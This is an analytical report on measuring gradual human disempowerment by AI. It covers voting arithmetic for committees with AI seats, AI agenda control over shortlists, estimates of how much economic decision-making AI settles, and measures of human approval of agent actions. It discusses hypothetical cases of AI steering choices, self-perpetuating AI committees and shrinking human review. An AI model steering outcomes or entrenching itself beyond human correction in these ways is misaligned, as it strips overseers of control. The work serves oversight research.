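Suppose a hospital group's purchasing committee has three members and decides by majority. Any two members who agree can settle any question, so the minimal decisive coalitions are the three possible pairs. The table shows how the makeup of these pairs changes as the group gives seats to AI.

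| Seats held by AI | Members needed | All-human pairs | Mixed pairs | All-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With one AI member, the two people decide every contract they agree on. The AI's vote decides the rest, so if the people split on 30 percent of contracts, the AI determines 30 percent of the outcomes.

With two AI members, the remaining person's vote matters only when the AI systems disagree. If two different systems agree 70 percent of the time, the person decides 30 percent of cases. If both seats run on the same model and agree 98 percent of the time, the person decides 2 percent. Two copies that always agreed would act as one voter with two votes and decide every case.

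The column for members needed shows two in every row, so an assessor who tracked only the size of minimal coalitions would see no change as AI went from no seats to all of them. Tracking who is in the coalitions reveals the change but can exaggerate it early on. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, any five members can settle a question, and there are 126 such groups of five. Giving one seat to AI reduces the number of all-human groups to 56. A second AI seat reduces it to 21, a third to 6, a fourth to 1 and a fifth to none. After the first handover, the eight remaining people can still easily outvote the AI, but they have less room to disagree among themselves. With four AI seats, the five remaining people can still settle any question, but only if they all agree.

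If an assessor applied the one-half marker to the share of all-human coalitions, a committee of nine would cross it at the first AI seat. But AI members could outvote united human members only once they held five seats. Reporting only one of these facts would mislead readers.

All of this concerns power under the rules, which may differ from what happens in practice. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), an earlier RAND paper, makes the same reservation about its analysis of voting rules, which it describes as useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient. If the two people on the committee of three always copy the AI member's vote, AI decides everything, although they still count as an all-human pair in the table.

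### Losing power without losing a vote

Moon and Boudreaux call giving committee seats to AI "AI enfranchisement." They describe two other pathways by which AI reduces human agency, and neither involves an AI vote.

Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the hospital group dismisses two of the three committee members because AI now does the analysis, and the remaining manager decides alone. The composition is still entirely human, since the only decisive coalition is that manager, but the size of the minimal coalition has fallen from two to one. The loss shows up only in size, which is a good reason to report the two measures together.

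The other pathway is agenda control. Suppose the three people keep their votes, but ten firms bid for the contract and an AI system chooses the two bids that the committee will see. Each person votes for whichever of the two they prefer. If the system picked the two at random, it would leave out any particular bid 80% of the time, even one that all three people would have ranked first.

A system that knew the three rankings could make any one of at least nine of the ten bids win. At most one bid can lose a head-to-head vote against every other bid, because if there were two, one of them would have to beat the other. The system could make any other bid win by pairing it with a bid that it beats, and the committee would still vote freely and honestly.

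Whether the RAND metrics detect this depends on which decision the assessor counts. If it is the choice between the two listed bids, any two of the three people can still decide it, so nothing has changed. If it is the choice among all ten, people can guarantee that a particular bid wins only if the AI system lists it and two of them vote for it, so every minimal coalition includes the system. Counted that way, having AI draw up the shortlist takes more decision authority from the people than giving it one of the three seats, which would leave two people who could decide without it.

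Political scientists knew about this kind of power long before AI. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) calls it a familiar lesson of earlier research that a strategic agenda-setter can generally steer a group towards the outcomes they prefer. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) quotes Robert Dahl's requirement that in a democracy the people alone should decide how matters reach the agenda, and a maxim that calls defining the alternatives the "supreme instrument" of power. The hospital group could protect itself by letting any member add a bid to the list, although this helps only if members can find out which bids exist.

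The shortlist may also reflect choices that the organisation using the system never made. Companies that sell AI models train them towards chosen values before release, and customers can adjust the instructions but not the training. Park calls the range of recommendations a model can still produce its behavioural feasible set, and calculates how far a model must be able to move from its usual behaviour to reverse a recommendation. The distance is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. A model that recommends an option 90 percent of the time under neutral wording must be able to move about 0.51 nats, compared with 1.61 nats at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent.

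Park tested this on 20 business scenarios, comparing versions of one model from before and after training towards the company's values. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The same training also blocks harmful advice, so this rigidity isn't simply a defect. But it means the assessor also has to consider the company whose values the model was trained towards. If most hospital groups bought the same model, the same kinds of bids might disappear from all their shortlists without any group having decided to exclude them.

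### When heavy use is not a loss of control

Any of these counts can include useful help that involves no loss of control. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticizes many proposed metrics for not distinguishing empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. He argues that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense, and many people would see it as a good thing. He thinks it is hard to find any measure of AI adoption that clearly tracks disempowerment.

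AI can gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for AI's empowerment to lead to people's disempowerment, using philosophers' distinction between "power to", the ability to bring things about, and "power over", control of other people. A programmer with a good coding agent has more power to build software than before. If she can no longer build software without it, the company that sells the agent may have gained power over her. Both can happen at once, and the share of code that AI writes would not distinguish these changes.

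Krueger suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. He also suggests trying formal measures of power, which roughly capture how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their present position. He warns against training AI to maximise such a measure, giving the example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do. That person would not be particularly empowered.

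Suppose two firms both let AI write 90 percent of their code. At one, the engineers reject a third of the AI's proposed designs, can explain why the program fails, and recently had it rebuilt after customers disliked it. At the other, the engineers accept every design, ask the AI to explain each failure, and no longer request changes it advises against. The adoption figure is the same, but the engineers at the first firm are plainly still in charge. The best way to tell such firms apart is to check whether results change when people change their minds. An assessor could look for cases where people asked for something different and record whether they got it.

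In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests related signs, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority covers one task or many. He puts more weight on the trend than on any single measurement. That seems right, since a low override rate could mean that people have given up challenging the AI or that the AI is usually correct.

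Interviews have a weakness too, because people may like help that reduces their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with Claude and rated, among other things, how far users treated it as an authority, on a scale from treating it as a tool or peer to declaring complete submission to its wisdom. In its account of the research, Anthropic reports that users tended to view potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but rate them poorly when they appeared to have acted on the results. It also found that such conversations were becoming more common.

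An assessor who interviewed people straight after they used AI would therefore probably hear too little about lost control, and would do better to interview them again after they had lived with the consequences. The study is limited as evidence for gradual disempowerment because a company was studying its own product, and because the ratings concern individual users, whereas the economic and political accounts of disempowerment are about institutions.

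### An end state or a tipping point

Moon and Boudreaux's RAND model has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They recommend measuring how far a society or organisation is from this state, which they associate with irreversibility. The article in The Washington Stand went further and called the permanence of the loss RAND's "most sobering finding". But Moon and Boudreaux take the idea of a point of no return from other theories, and their own contribution is a way of describing who holds power at a given time.

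A tipping point requires an end state and a process that, past some point, continues by itself or resists reversal. Suppose two hospital groups each have a purchasing committee of two AI systems and one person. At the first, a board of human directors appoints the committee and can replace its members at any meeting. At the second, the committee fills its own vacancies by majority vote. Both committees have the same decisive coalitions for purchasing, so the three metrics give the same results for each. But only the second group's AI systems can keep their majority for as long as they agree. An assessor should therefore also apply the metrics to whoever appoints the committee members.

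The definition of the end state can also mislead when used by itself. A jury that must be unanimous meets the definition because it has exactly one minimal decisive coalition, all twelve jurors, but no one would say that its members have lost their agency. A committee of three different AI systems that decides by majority has three minimal coalitions, so it falls outside the definition even though it includes no people. Presumably the definition is meant to be read together with composition, and distance from the end state is informative only when an assessor also reports composition.

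In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss might be permanent, though he calls the end state hypothetical. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These claims are plausible, but none of them follows from counting coalitions. Consistent with this, Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

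Repeated measurement could help, but the results would need careful interpretation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting or long-term studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Moon and Boudreaux hope their metrics will show when erosion speeds up. In the committee of nine, however, the number of all-human coalitions falls by 70 with the first AI seat, 35 with the second, 15 with the third, 5 with the fourth and 1 with the fifth. A group that handed over one seat a year would appear to lose control rapidly at first and then more slowly, although it did the same thing every year. The curve comes from the arithmetic of choosing five members out of nine, and it doesn't show whether the group could take a seat back.

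Evidence of a tipping point would have to come from attempts by many organisations to take decisions back from AI. If those that had handed over more than a certain amount failed far more often than those just below it, that amount would be the threshold the theories assume. If failures rose steadily with the amount handed over, there would be good reason to worry about delegation but no particular point at which to draw the line.

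## Measuring how much of the economy AI decides

The economic-share threshold depends on the share of decisions, by value, that AI makes with no person deciding the case. Statistical offices don't publish this figure. They publish wages, spending and the share of firms that use AI, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several new indicators that would come closer to measuring it. An assessor has to know what each figure leaves out before combining them into an estimate.

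### Who gets the income

The oldest indicator is labour's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60 percent in the United States. If AI replaces workers, the share should fall. But the share measures pay, which can change without any change in who makes the decisions.

Suppose a freight company adds $10 million of value a year and pays $6 million of it to its staff. An AI system takes over the choice of routes and carriers, while the dispatchers stay on at the same pay to deal with customers. Labour's share of value added is still 60 percent, although AI now makes the company's main operating decisions. A rival with the same figures buys conveyor belts, dismisses a third of its staff and pays the rest $4 million. People still make all the decisions at the rival, but its labour share falls to 40 percent.

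Labour's share also reacts late. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company that stops hiring cuts its wage bill only as people leave, so its labour share could take years to fall even if decisions moved to AI within months. Broader surveys show an even smaller effect on jobs so far. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 percent of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026).

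Even a clear fall in labour's share of income would be hard to interpret. Economists were debating such a decline before generative AI existed, and oil-producing countries have low labour shares for reasons unrelated to AI. A fall would be better evidence if it were concentrated in the industries that use AI most.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring an AI share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. The money a firm pays for AI ends up as wages for the vendor's engineers, profit for the vendor's shareholders, and payments for chips and electricity. If a hospital group replaces a purchasing office that cost $3 million a year with software that costs $1 million, a statistician could value AI's contribution at $1 million, the price of the software, or at $3 million, the cost of the work it replaced.

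Price is easier to collect, but it can fall while AI makes more decisions. Inc. Russia reported that, in the payments company Ramp's data for October 2026, the average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text by which vendors charge for AI, fell 21 percent in a single month. If that rate continued for a year, the price would fall by about 94 percent. AI's share of spending could then shrink even as firms handed it more decisions.

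Counting hours exaggerates in the opposite direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Counting hours would give AI about 86 percent of the work there, but would not show who made the decisions.

### Large decisions and unsupervised spending

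Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, both of which are closer to the threshold.

No public count of major decisions appears to exist, but the four-country survey provides some evidence about the executives who make them. They used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week, and 28 percent of them did not use it at all. Use was growing quickly, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in slightly less than a year, but executives who spend so little time with AI are probably not letting it make major decisions, such as which factories to close.

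Their staff may still use AI to prepare the options. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small firms. Among the businesses that used AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. This gives AI agenda control at most, since the owners presumably still decide, but a count of who signs major decisions would miss much of AI's influence on them.

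An assessor could estimate AI's share of major decisions directly by sampling them. Suppose auditors visit 100 firms, take the ten largest commitments each firm made that year, and find out who could have changed each one. If AI had primarily made none of the 1,000 decisions, a standard rule for samples with no hits would put the true share below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions from the same firm probably resemble one another. In the worst case, the sample would be equivalent to only 100 independent decisions, and the limit would rise to about 3 percent. Both limits are far below one half, so even a small audit would settle whether AI makes most major decisions.

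Unsupervised AI spending matches the threshold best, because it counts money and excludes purchases that a person approved. The available data cover spending on AI rather than spending by AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses Ramp's payment records and reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. A month later, Ramp's figure was 56.8 percent, out of more than 85,000 companies.

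Among the companies in Ramp's records, the median company spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the top 1 percent had a median of about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimated that about 1 percent of these companies supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Spending doesn't measure how much authority the AI has. A $16 subscription could run a program that places $1 million of orders. Engineering departments accounted for 72 percent of the spending Ramp could classify, and AI there may write a lot of code that a person then reviews.

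Customer support is worth watching because its share of AI spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and a support system may be able to grant refunds or close complaints by itself. Support departments often choose cheap models, so their spending would understate the number of decisions those models make.

Measuring spending by AI would require banks and payment companies to record whether an AI agent started a transaction and whether a person confirmed it. These records would miss decisions that involve no payment, such as turning down a job applicant or discarding a bid. They could also overstate how much money AI controls, because a program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares 100 times in a day makes $100 million of purchases but never controls more than $1 million. An assessor would therefore need to count net commitments.

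### How many firms use AI

Adoption is the only indicator with frequent, official data. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation, about 200,000 every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, compiles the results. In mid-November 2025, 17.3 percent of American businesses with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. The figure was 21.8 percent in late July 2026, 24.6 percent in early October and 25.0 percent at the start of November.

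The bureau has recently changed the question in that series twice. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question to any business function. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that in September 2025, under the old wording, about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI, compared with about 30 percent in February 2026 under the new wording. The change in wording probably caused most of that increase.

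In October 2026, to comply with an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added that this was formerly called AI. The reading fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then rose to 25.0, so the new term doesn't seem to have changed the answers much, though two readings are too few to be sure.

The answers also come from a minority of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer questionnaire that the bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, a response rate of around 10 percent. If firms that use AI are more or less likely than others to respond, the estimate could be wrong by more than its published margin of error.

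Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they ask different people.

- In March 2026, about 55 percent of American workers reported using AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).
- In the four-country executive survey, 78 percent of American firms used AI, as did 69 percent of firms overall, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.
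- In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 percent of the small firms used AI.

These figures can all be accurate, because they measure different uses of AI in different groups of firms. Workers may use chatbots without the owner's knowledge, and Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Goldman Sachs surveyed alumni of its own programme, who are probably more interested in new tools than the average business owner. Ramp's customers tend to be firms that already use digital finance tools.

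Weighting changes the Census figure as well, because an unweighted count treats a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 30,000. When Bonney and colleagues weighted their 18 percent by employment, it rose to 32 percent. If the same ratio held in November 2026, the latest 25 percent would correspond to about 44 percent of employment. The weighted figure is better for the economic-share threshold, which concerns the economy rather than the number of firms.

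Even a perfect adoption figure would be a poor measure of AI's authority, because it would count a firm where one person uses AI to tidy up emails the same as a firm where AI pays the invoices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions. The most common are sales and marketing, at 52 percent, and strategy and business development, at 45 percent. Sourcing, the function that would choose the hospital group's gloves, is among the least common, along with production and distribution.

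AI adoption also varies by industry. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The national average could therefore stay low even if AI took over most decisions in one sector, though that alone would not cross the threshold.

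### From using AI to handing over work

Surveys of AI agents seem to come closer to measuring delegation, because an agent can act without being told each step. In *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent.

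The McKinsey figures come from 1,719 people in 97 nations who answered an online survey in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI, but the respondents may not represent all large firms. An organisation counts as scaling agents even if it does so in only one function. The rates for individual functions are much lower, with 12 percent of respondents reporting that they were scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. None of these figures shows whether the agents need approval before they act.

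Bonney and colleagues asked the more useful question of whether firms use AI to help people with tasks or to replace people in them. Among firms using AI, 66 percent used it only to help, so at most 34 percent had used it to replace people in any task. Of the firms that had, 71 percent had done so for only a small number of tasks, leaving 29 percent that had gone further. Since 18 percent of firms used AI at all, at most about 1.8 percent of American firms (0.18 × 0.34 × 0.29), or one in 55, had used AI to replace people in more than a small number of tasks last winter. Larger firms use AI more, so the figure weighted by employment would probably be higher.

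Records of what people ask AI to do are another kind of evidence. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts use of Claude into augmentation, where people collaborate with the model, and automation, where they delegate to it. The January 2026 edition covered a million consumer conversations and a million requests that businesses sent through their own software, all from November 2025. Augmentation made up 51.7 percent of use, according to a ZDNet Korea report on that edition. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that consumers more often collaborated, while businesses more often automated.

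These records don't establish that AI makes nearly half of the decisions in them. If a purchasing manager asks Claude for a complete report on five bidders and accepts it without changes, that looks like automation, but the manager still has to sign the contract. Business software that sends requests automatically may act on the answers unsupervised or queue them for a person to read. The index also covers only people and firms that already use one company's models.

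The June 2026 edition added a survey of 9,700 users, which Shinde describes in *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work*. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their jobs and pay. But in tasks associated with better-paid occupations, people collaborated with Claude more often than they let it do the work for them. If well-paid workers make the most valuable decisions, AI's share of decisions by value is probably lower than its share of tasks.

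*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya, 2026) estimated how much work people could delegate to AI agents, whether or not they do. Two language models rated all 18,796 tasks in a standard American database of occupations, using a scale and a list of barriers that he had fixed in advance. He then weighted the tasks by employment in 146 countries. About 35.2 percent of working time worldwide went to tasks that people could delegate at least partly, and only 2.5 percent to tasks they could delegate fully. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be fully delegable.

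Using AI to judge what AI can do is a weakness, but a person who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' ratings agreed with them closely, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ratings are still about ability, and an organisation can hand over a decision that AI is bad at making.

### An estimate from three shares

Combining these sources gives a rough estimate of the economic share, which is the product of three quantities. Adoption is the share of the economy in firms that use AI. Reach is the share of those firms' decisions, by value, that they put to AI. The unreviewed share is the part of the decisions put to AI that take effect with no person involved. If adoption is 0.22, reach is 0.10 and the unreviewed share is 0.27, AI settles about 0.6 percent of the economy's decisions (0.22 × 0.10 × 0.27).

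The table varies adoption across the figures above and adds a deliberately generous case.

| Case | Adoption | Reach | Unreviewed share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census firms, late July 2026 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.6% |
| Census firms, November 2026 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| Adjusted for employment | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.2% |
| US firms in the executive survey | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.1% |
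| Generous assumptions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9.0% |

Some inputs are more reliable than others. Adoption is measured, but the Census figure is a share of firms, used as a proxy for a share of the economy. The unreviewed share of 0.27 is also measured, but it covers only AI agents' actions in Anthropic's records, and gives the portion that showed no sign of human involvement. It reflects one company's customers, counts every action equally regardless of value, and may not apply to older systems, such as software that rejects loan applications automatically.

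The 0.10 for reach is an assumption, and the closest evidence is about time. In the Census Bureau's survey of workers, 56 percent of those who had used AI in the previous week estimated that it had saved them two hours or less, which is at most 5 percent of a 40-hour week. Executives' 1.5 hours a week suggest a similar scale. If AI's share of decisions matched its share of hours, 0.10 would be on the high side. But a few large contracts can make up most of a firm's spending, as at Southgate, so a firm's reach by value could be much larger than its share of hours.

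Every input in the generous case is an assumption. Its adoption rate of 0.60 roughly matches the rate Bonney and colleagues found among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, so the case applies the rate of the heaviest adopters to the whole economy. The result of 9 percent is also well above the 2.5 percent of working time that Espinal Maya rated as fully delegable. Shares of time and value aren't directly comparable, so the gap doesn't rule out 9 percent, but it makes that figure a poor guess about the present.

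Neither result is close to the working marker. The 0.6 percent estimate is about one eighty-fourth of one half and one forty-second of one quarter. The generous 9 percent estimate is less than a fifth of one half and just over a third of one quarter. The choice between markers therefore does not change the conclusion for 2026.

Multiplying averages can understate AI's share of decisions if the firms that use AI most also review it least. Suppose the economy has two halves. In one, adoption is 0.40, reach 0.18 and the unreviewed share 0.50, so AI settles 3.6 percent of decisions. In the other, the values are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, and AI settles almost none. The averages across both halves are 0.22, 0.10 and 0.27, which multiply to 0.6 percent, but AI settles 1.8 percent, three times as much. An error of this kind would not change the conclusion, but it is a good reason to make the estimate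 sector by sector when the data allow.

For the result to reach one half, the main marker, the three shares would have to average about 0.79 each. If every firm used AI for every decision and people kept reviewing AI as often as they do now, the result would be 27 percent, which is above the marker of one quarter but below one half. The result can therefore reach one half only if people also review a smaller share of what AI does.

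### Whether diffusion takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around the new motors. On this view, as models improve, what AI could do grows much faster than what firms let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which would keep the share of unreviewed decisions low.

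In late 2025, there was good evidence that AI use at work had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent. It also reported that use at American firms in Ramp's data had levelled off after reaching 40 percent in early 2025. Another tracker found that 12.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2025, up from 12.1 percent a year earlier.

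Adoption has since sped up. The Census question stayed the same from November 2025 to early October 2026, and the share of firms using AI rose by 2.5 points in the first 22 weeks of that period and by 4.8 points in the remaining 24. At the later pace, adoption would rise from 25 to 60 percent in about three and a half years. Ramp's figure, which had seemed to level off at 40 percent, reached 56.8 percent.

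Firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had matched those plans by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and it was 21.8 percent in late July. Firms' plans are a reasonable guide to adoption over the next six months, but not over the next decade.

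This is strong evidence that firms do not need decades to start using AI. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument depends mostly on what happens after a firm starts. Deeper change looks slow. Only 15 percent of the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though far more large firms were scaling agents. The companies that Anthropic interviewed often got the most value from AI by reorganising roles and workplaces around it, and the need for similar reorganisation slowed electrification.

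The disagreement is therefore mostly about reach and review, where the data are worst. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety requirements and the difficulty of changing organisations to slow this down. The flat profit figures slightly favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a firm feels little pressure to copy rivals whose AI has not yet made them more profitable. That pressure could grow quickly if a few firms showed large gains.

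If adoption rose to 0.60 while reach and the unreviewed share stayed the same, AI would settle about 1.6 percent of decisions. If reach also doubled every two years, it would be 0.80 after six years and AI would settle about 13 percent of decisions, still below the marker of one quarter. For AI to pass one quarter within that time, people would also have to review it less often, and economists have only begun to model what determines how often they do.

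### Review in economic models

*APort Vault* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, notes that recent scenarios for the whole economy include an "automation share", the fraction of tasks done by AI that it executes without human review. This is nearly the same as the unreviewed share. The modellers treat it as an exogenous property of the technology, which means they choose its value instead of deriving it from the model. This simplifies the calculation, but firms decide how much to review, and they may change how much they review after an expensive mistake.

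Other models leave out human review. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which examines how rapid AI adoption might strain the economy, treats a task as automatable once AI's ability at it passes a minimum level of human performance. It caps the share of automatable tasks according to how much work needs physical skill, emotional judgement, new creative ideas or, by law, a person. The model would treat an economy where people check every result the same as one where they check none, if both had the same automatable share.

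*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives review a more important role. It defines the "verifiable share" as the tasks that AI can do for less than a human worker's wage and whose results people can check at an acceptable cost. More computing power expands what AI can do, but people's ability to check depends on experience, which they lose as they do less of the work themselves. The verifiable share can therefore shrink while AI's abilities grow.

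Suppose AI could do 60 percent of tasks more cheaply than people, and people could afford to check the results of only 25 percent. At least 35 percent of tasks would then be profitable for AI to do but too expensive to check. Firms would have to either give up the savings on those tasks or let AI do them unchecked. The model allows for ways to narrow the gap, such as better records of what AI did and tools that help experienced people check faster. A firm that invested in these could hand over more work and still review it.

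The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how large the gap is today, but it suggests that the unreviewed share can rise without anyone relaxing the rules. For example, if a firm's AI makes 1,000 decisions a month and its staff have time to review 730, 27 percent go unreviewed. If the AI makes 2,000 decisions a month the following year and the staff still review 730, about 64 percent go unreviewed.

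## Measuring how often a person must still approve

How many AI decisions go unreviewed depends partly on how much time people have and partly on written approval rules. A hospital group's purchasing policy, for example, might require a manager to sign every contract above $10,000. For AI agents, the rule is usually a software setting, so an assessor can read it without interviewing anybody. The setting should specify who must approve, which actions need approval, and what happens if nobody replies.

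LatticeFlow AI's *Human approval for high risk actions* describes an audit that lists every tool an agent can use, such as one for sending messages or changing records, and checks whether each requires human approval. An agent gets the full score of 1.0 only if every enabled tool requires approval, apart from those on a list of exceptions.

Who approves an action is also a setting. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the configuration file for the company's coding agent, Codex, in which a single line hands approval to an automated reviewer. An audit that checked only whether approval was required would not show that an automated reviewer was giving it.

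### Four measures

Four measures show how a setting works out in use:

- The approval share is the share of an agent's actions that cannot take effect until a person says yes.
- The full-automatic share is the share of sessions, meaning continuous stretches of work with an agent, in which no action needs a person's approval.
- Irreversible-action coverage is the share of actions nobody can undo in which a person was involved beforehand.
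- Unattended time is how long an agent works between one human input and the next.

Each of these measures can mislead by itself. Suppose an AI purchasing agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, made up of 900 look-ups, 80 edits to draft contracts and 20 orders that suppliers will not cancel. If a manager must approve only the orders, the approval share is 2 percent and coverage of irreversible actions is 100 percent. If the agent must ask before every look-up and edit but has standing permission to place orders, the approval share is 98 percent, but coverage is zero because the manager approves none of the orders.

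Irreversible-action coverage is the closest of the four to the approval threshold, which is crossed when people stop fewer than half of the bad consequential decisions. The effective approval rate is the share of consequential decisions that reach a person, multiplied by the share of bad ones among them that the person stops. If only 40 percent reach a person, even careful reviewers cannot stop half of the bad ones unless bad decisions reach them more often than good ones do. Automated filters are meant to make this happen, so it matters which decisions they pass on.

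### What people let Claude do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) probably has the most detailed public measurements. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface (API). It also uses sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The researchers could follow these sessions from start to finish. Privacy rules kept them from reading the records, so Claude labelled each call.

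By those labels, 73 percent of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent were for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

The 73 percent measures how often a person was involved, which can mean giving instructions along the way without having to approve anything. It is an upper bound, because when Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved but sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. If one in ten of the "involved" labels were wrong, the true figure would be about 66 percent. Nearly a third would have to be wrong for it to fall below half. The economy-wide estimate used the remaining 27 percent as its unreviewed share, and raising that to 34 percent would barely change the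 result.

The post does not report how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, which is the number an assessor most needs. The sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls and about 270,000 calls with nobody involved, so the published totals are consistent with a person being involved in all of the irreversible calls or in none of them. If the labels were reliable, a random sample of 400 irreversible calls would be enough for Anthropic to estimate the share to within about five percentage points.

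People were less involved in more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87 percent of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom. The lower involvement isn't necessarily alarming, because complex decisions aren't always consequential. An experimental compiler can be complex but harmless, while a simple command can delete a database.

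In Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5 percent for new users.

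Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the glove contract example, this is the move from the approval stage to the intervention stage, where decision authority passes to the AI. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, though it concedes that the shift may be slower or look different where work is harder to check. Its view of oversight is reasonable for code, which people can test before they release it, but it fits poorly with actions such as sending an email, which a person can't undo by stepping in afterwards.

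The interruption rate also overstates how often people correct the agent. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, while 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the rest came from users who had received enough help. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would be correcting the agent in about 3 percent of turns.

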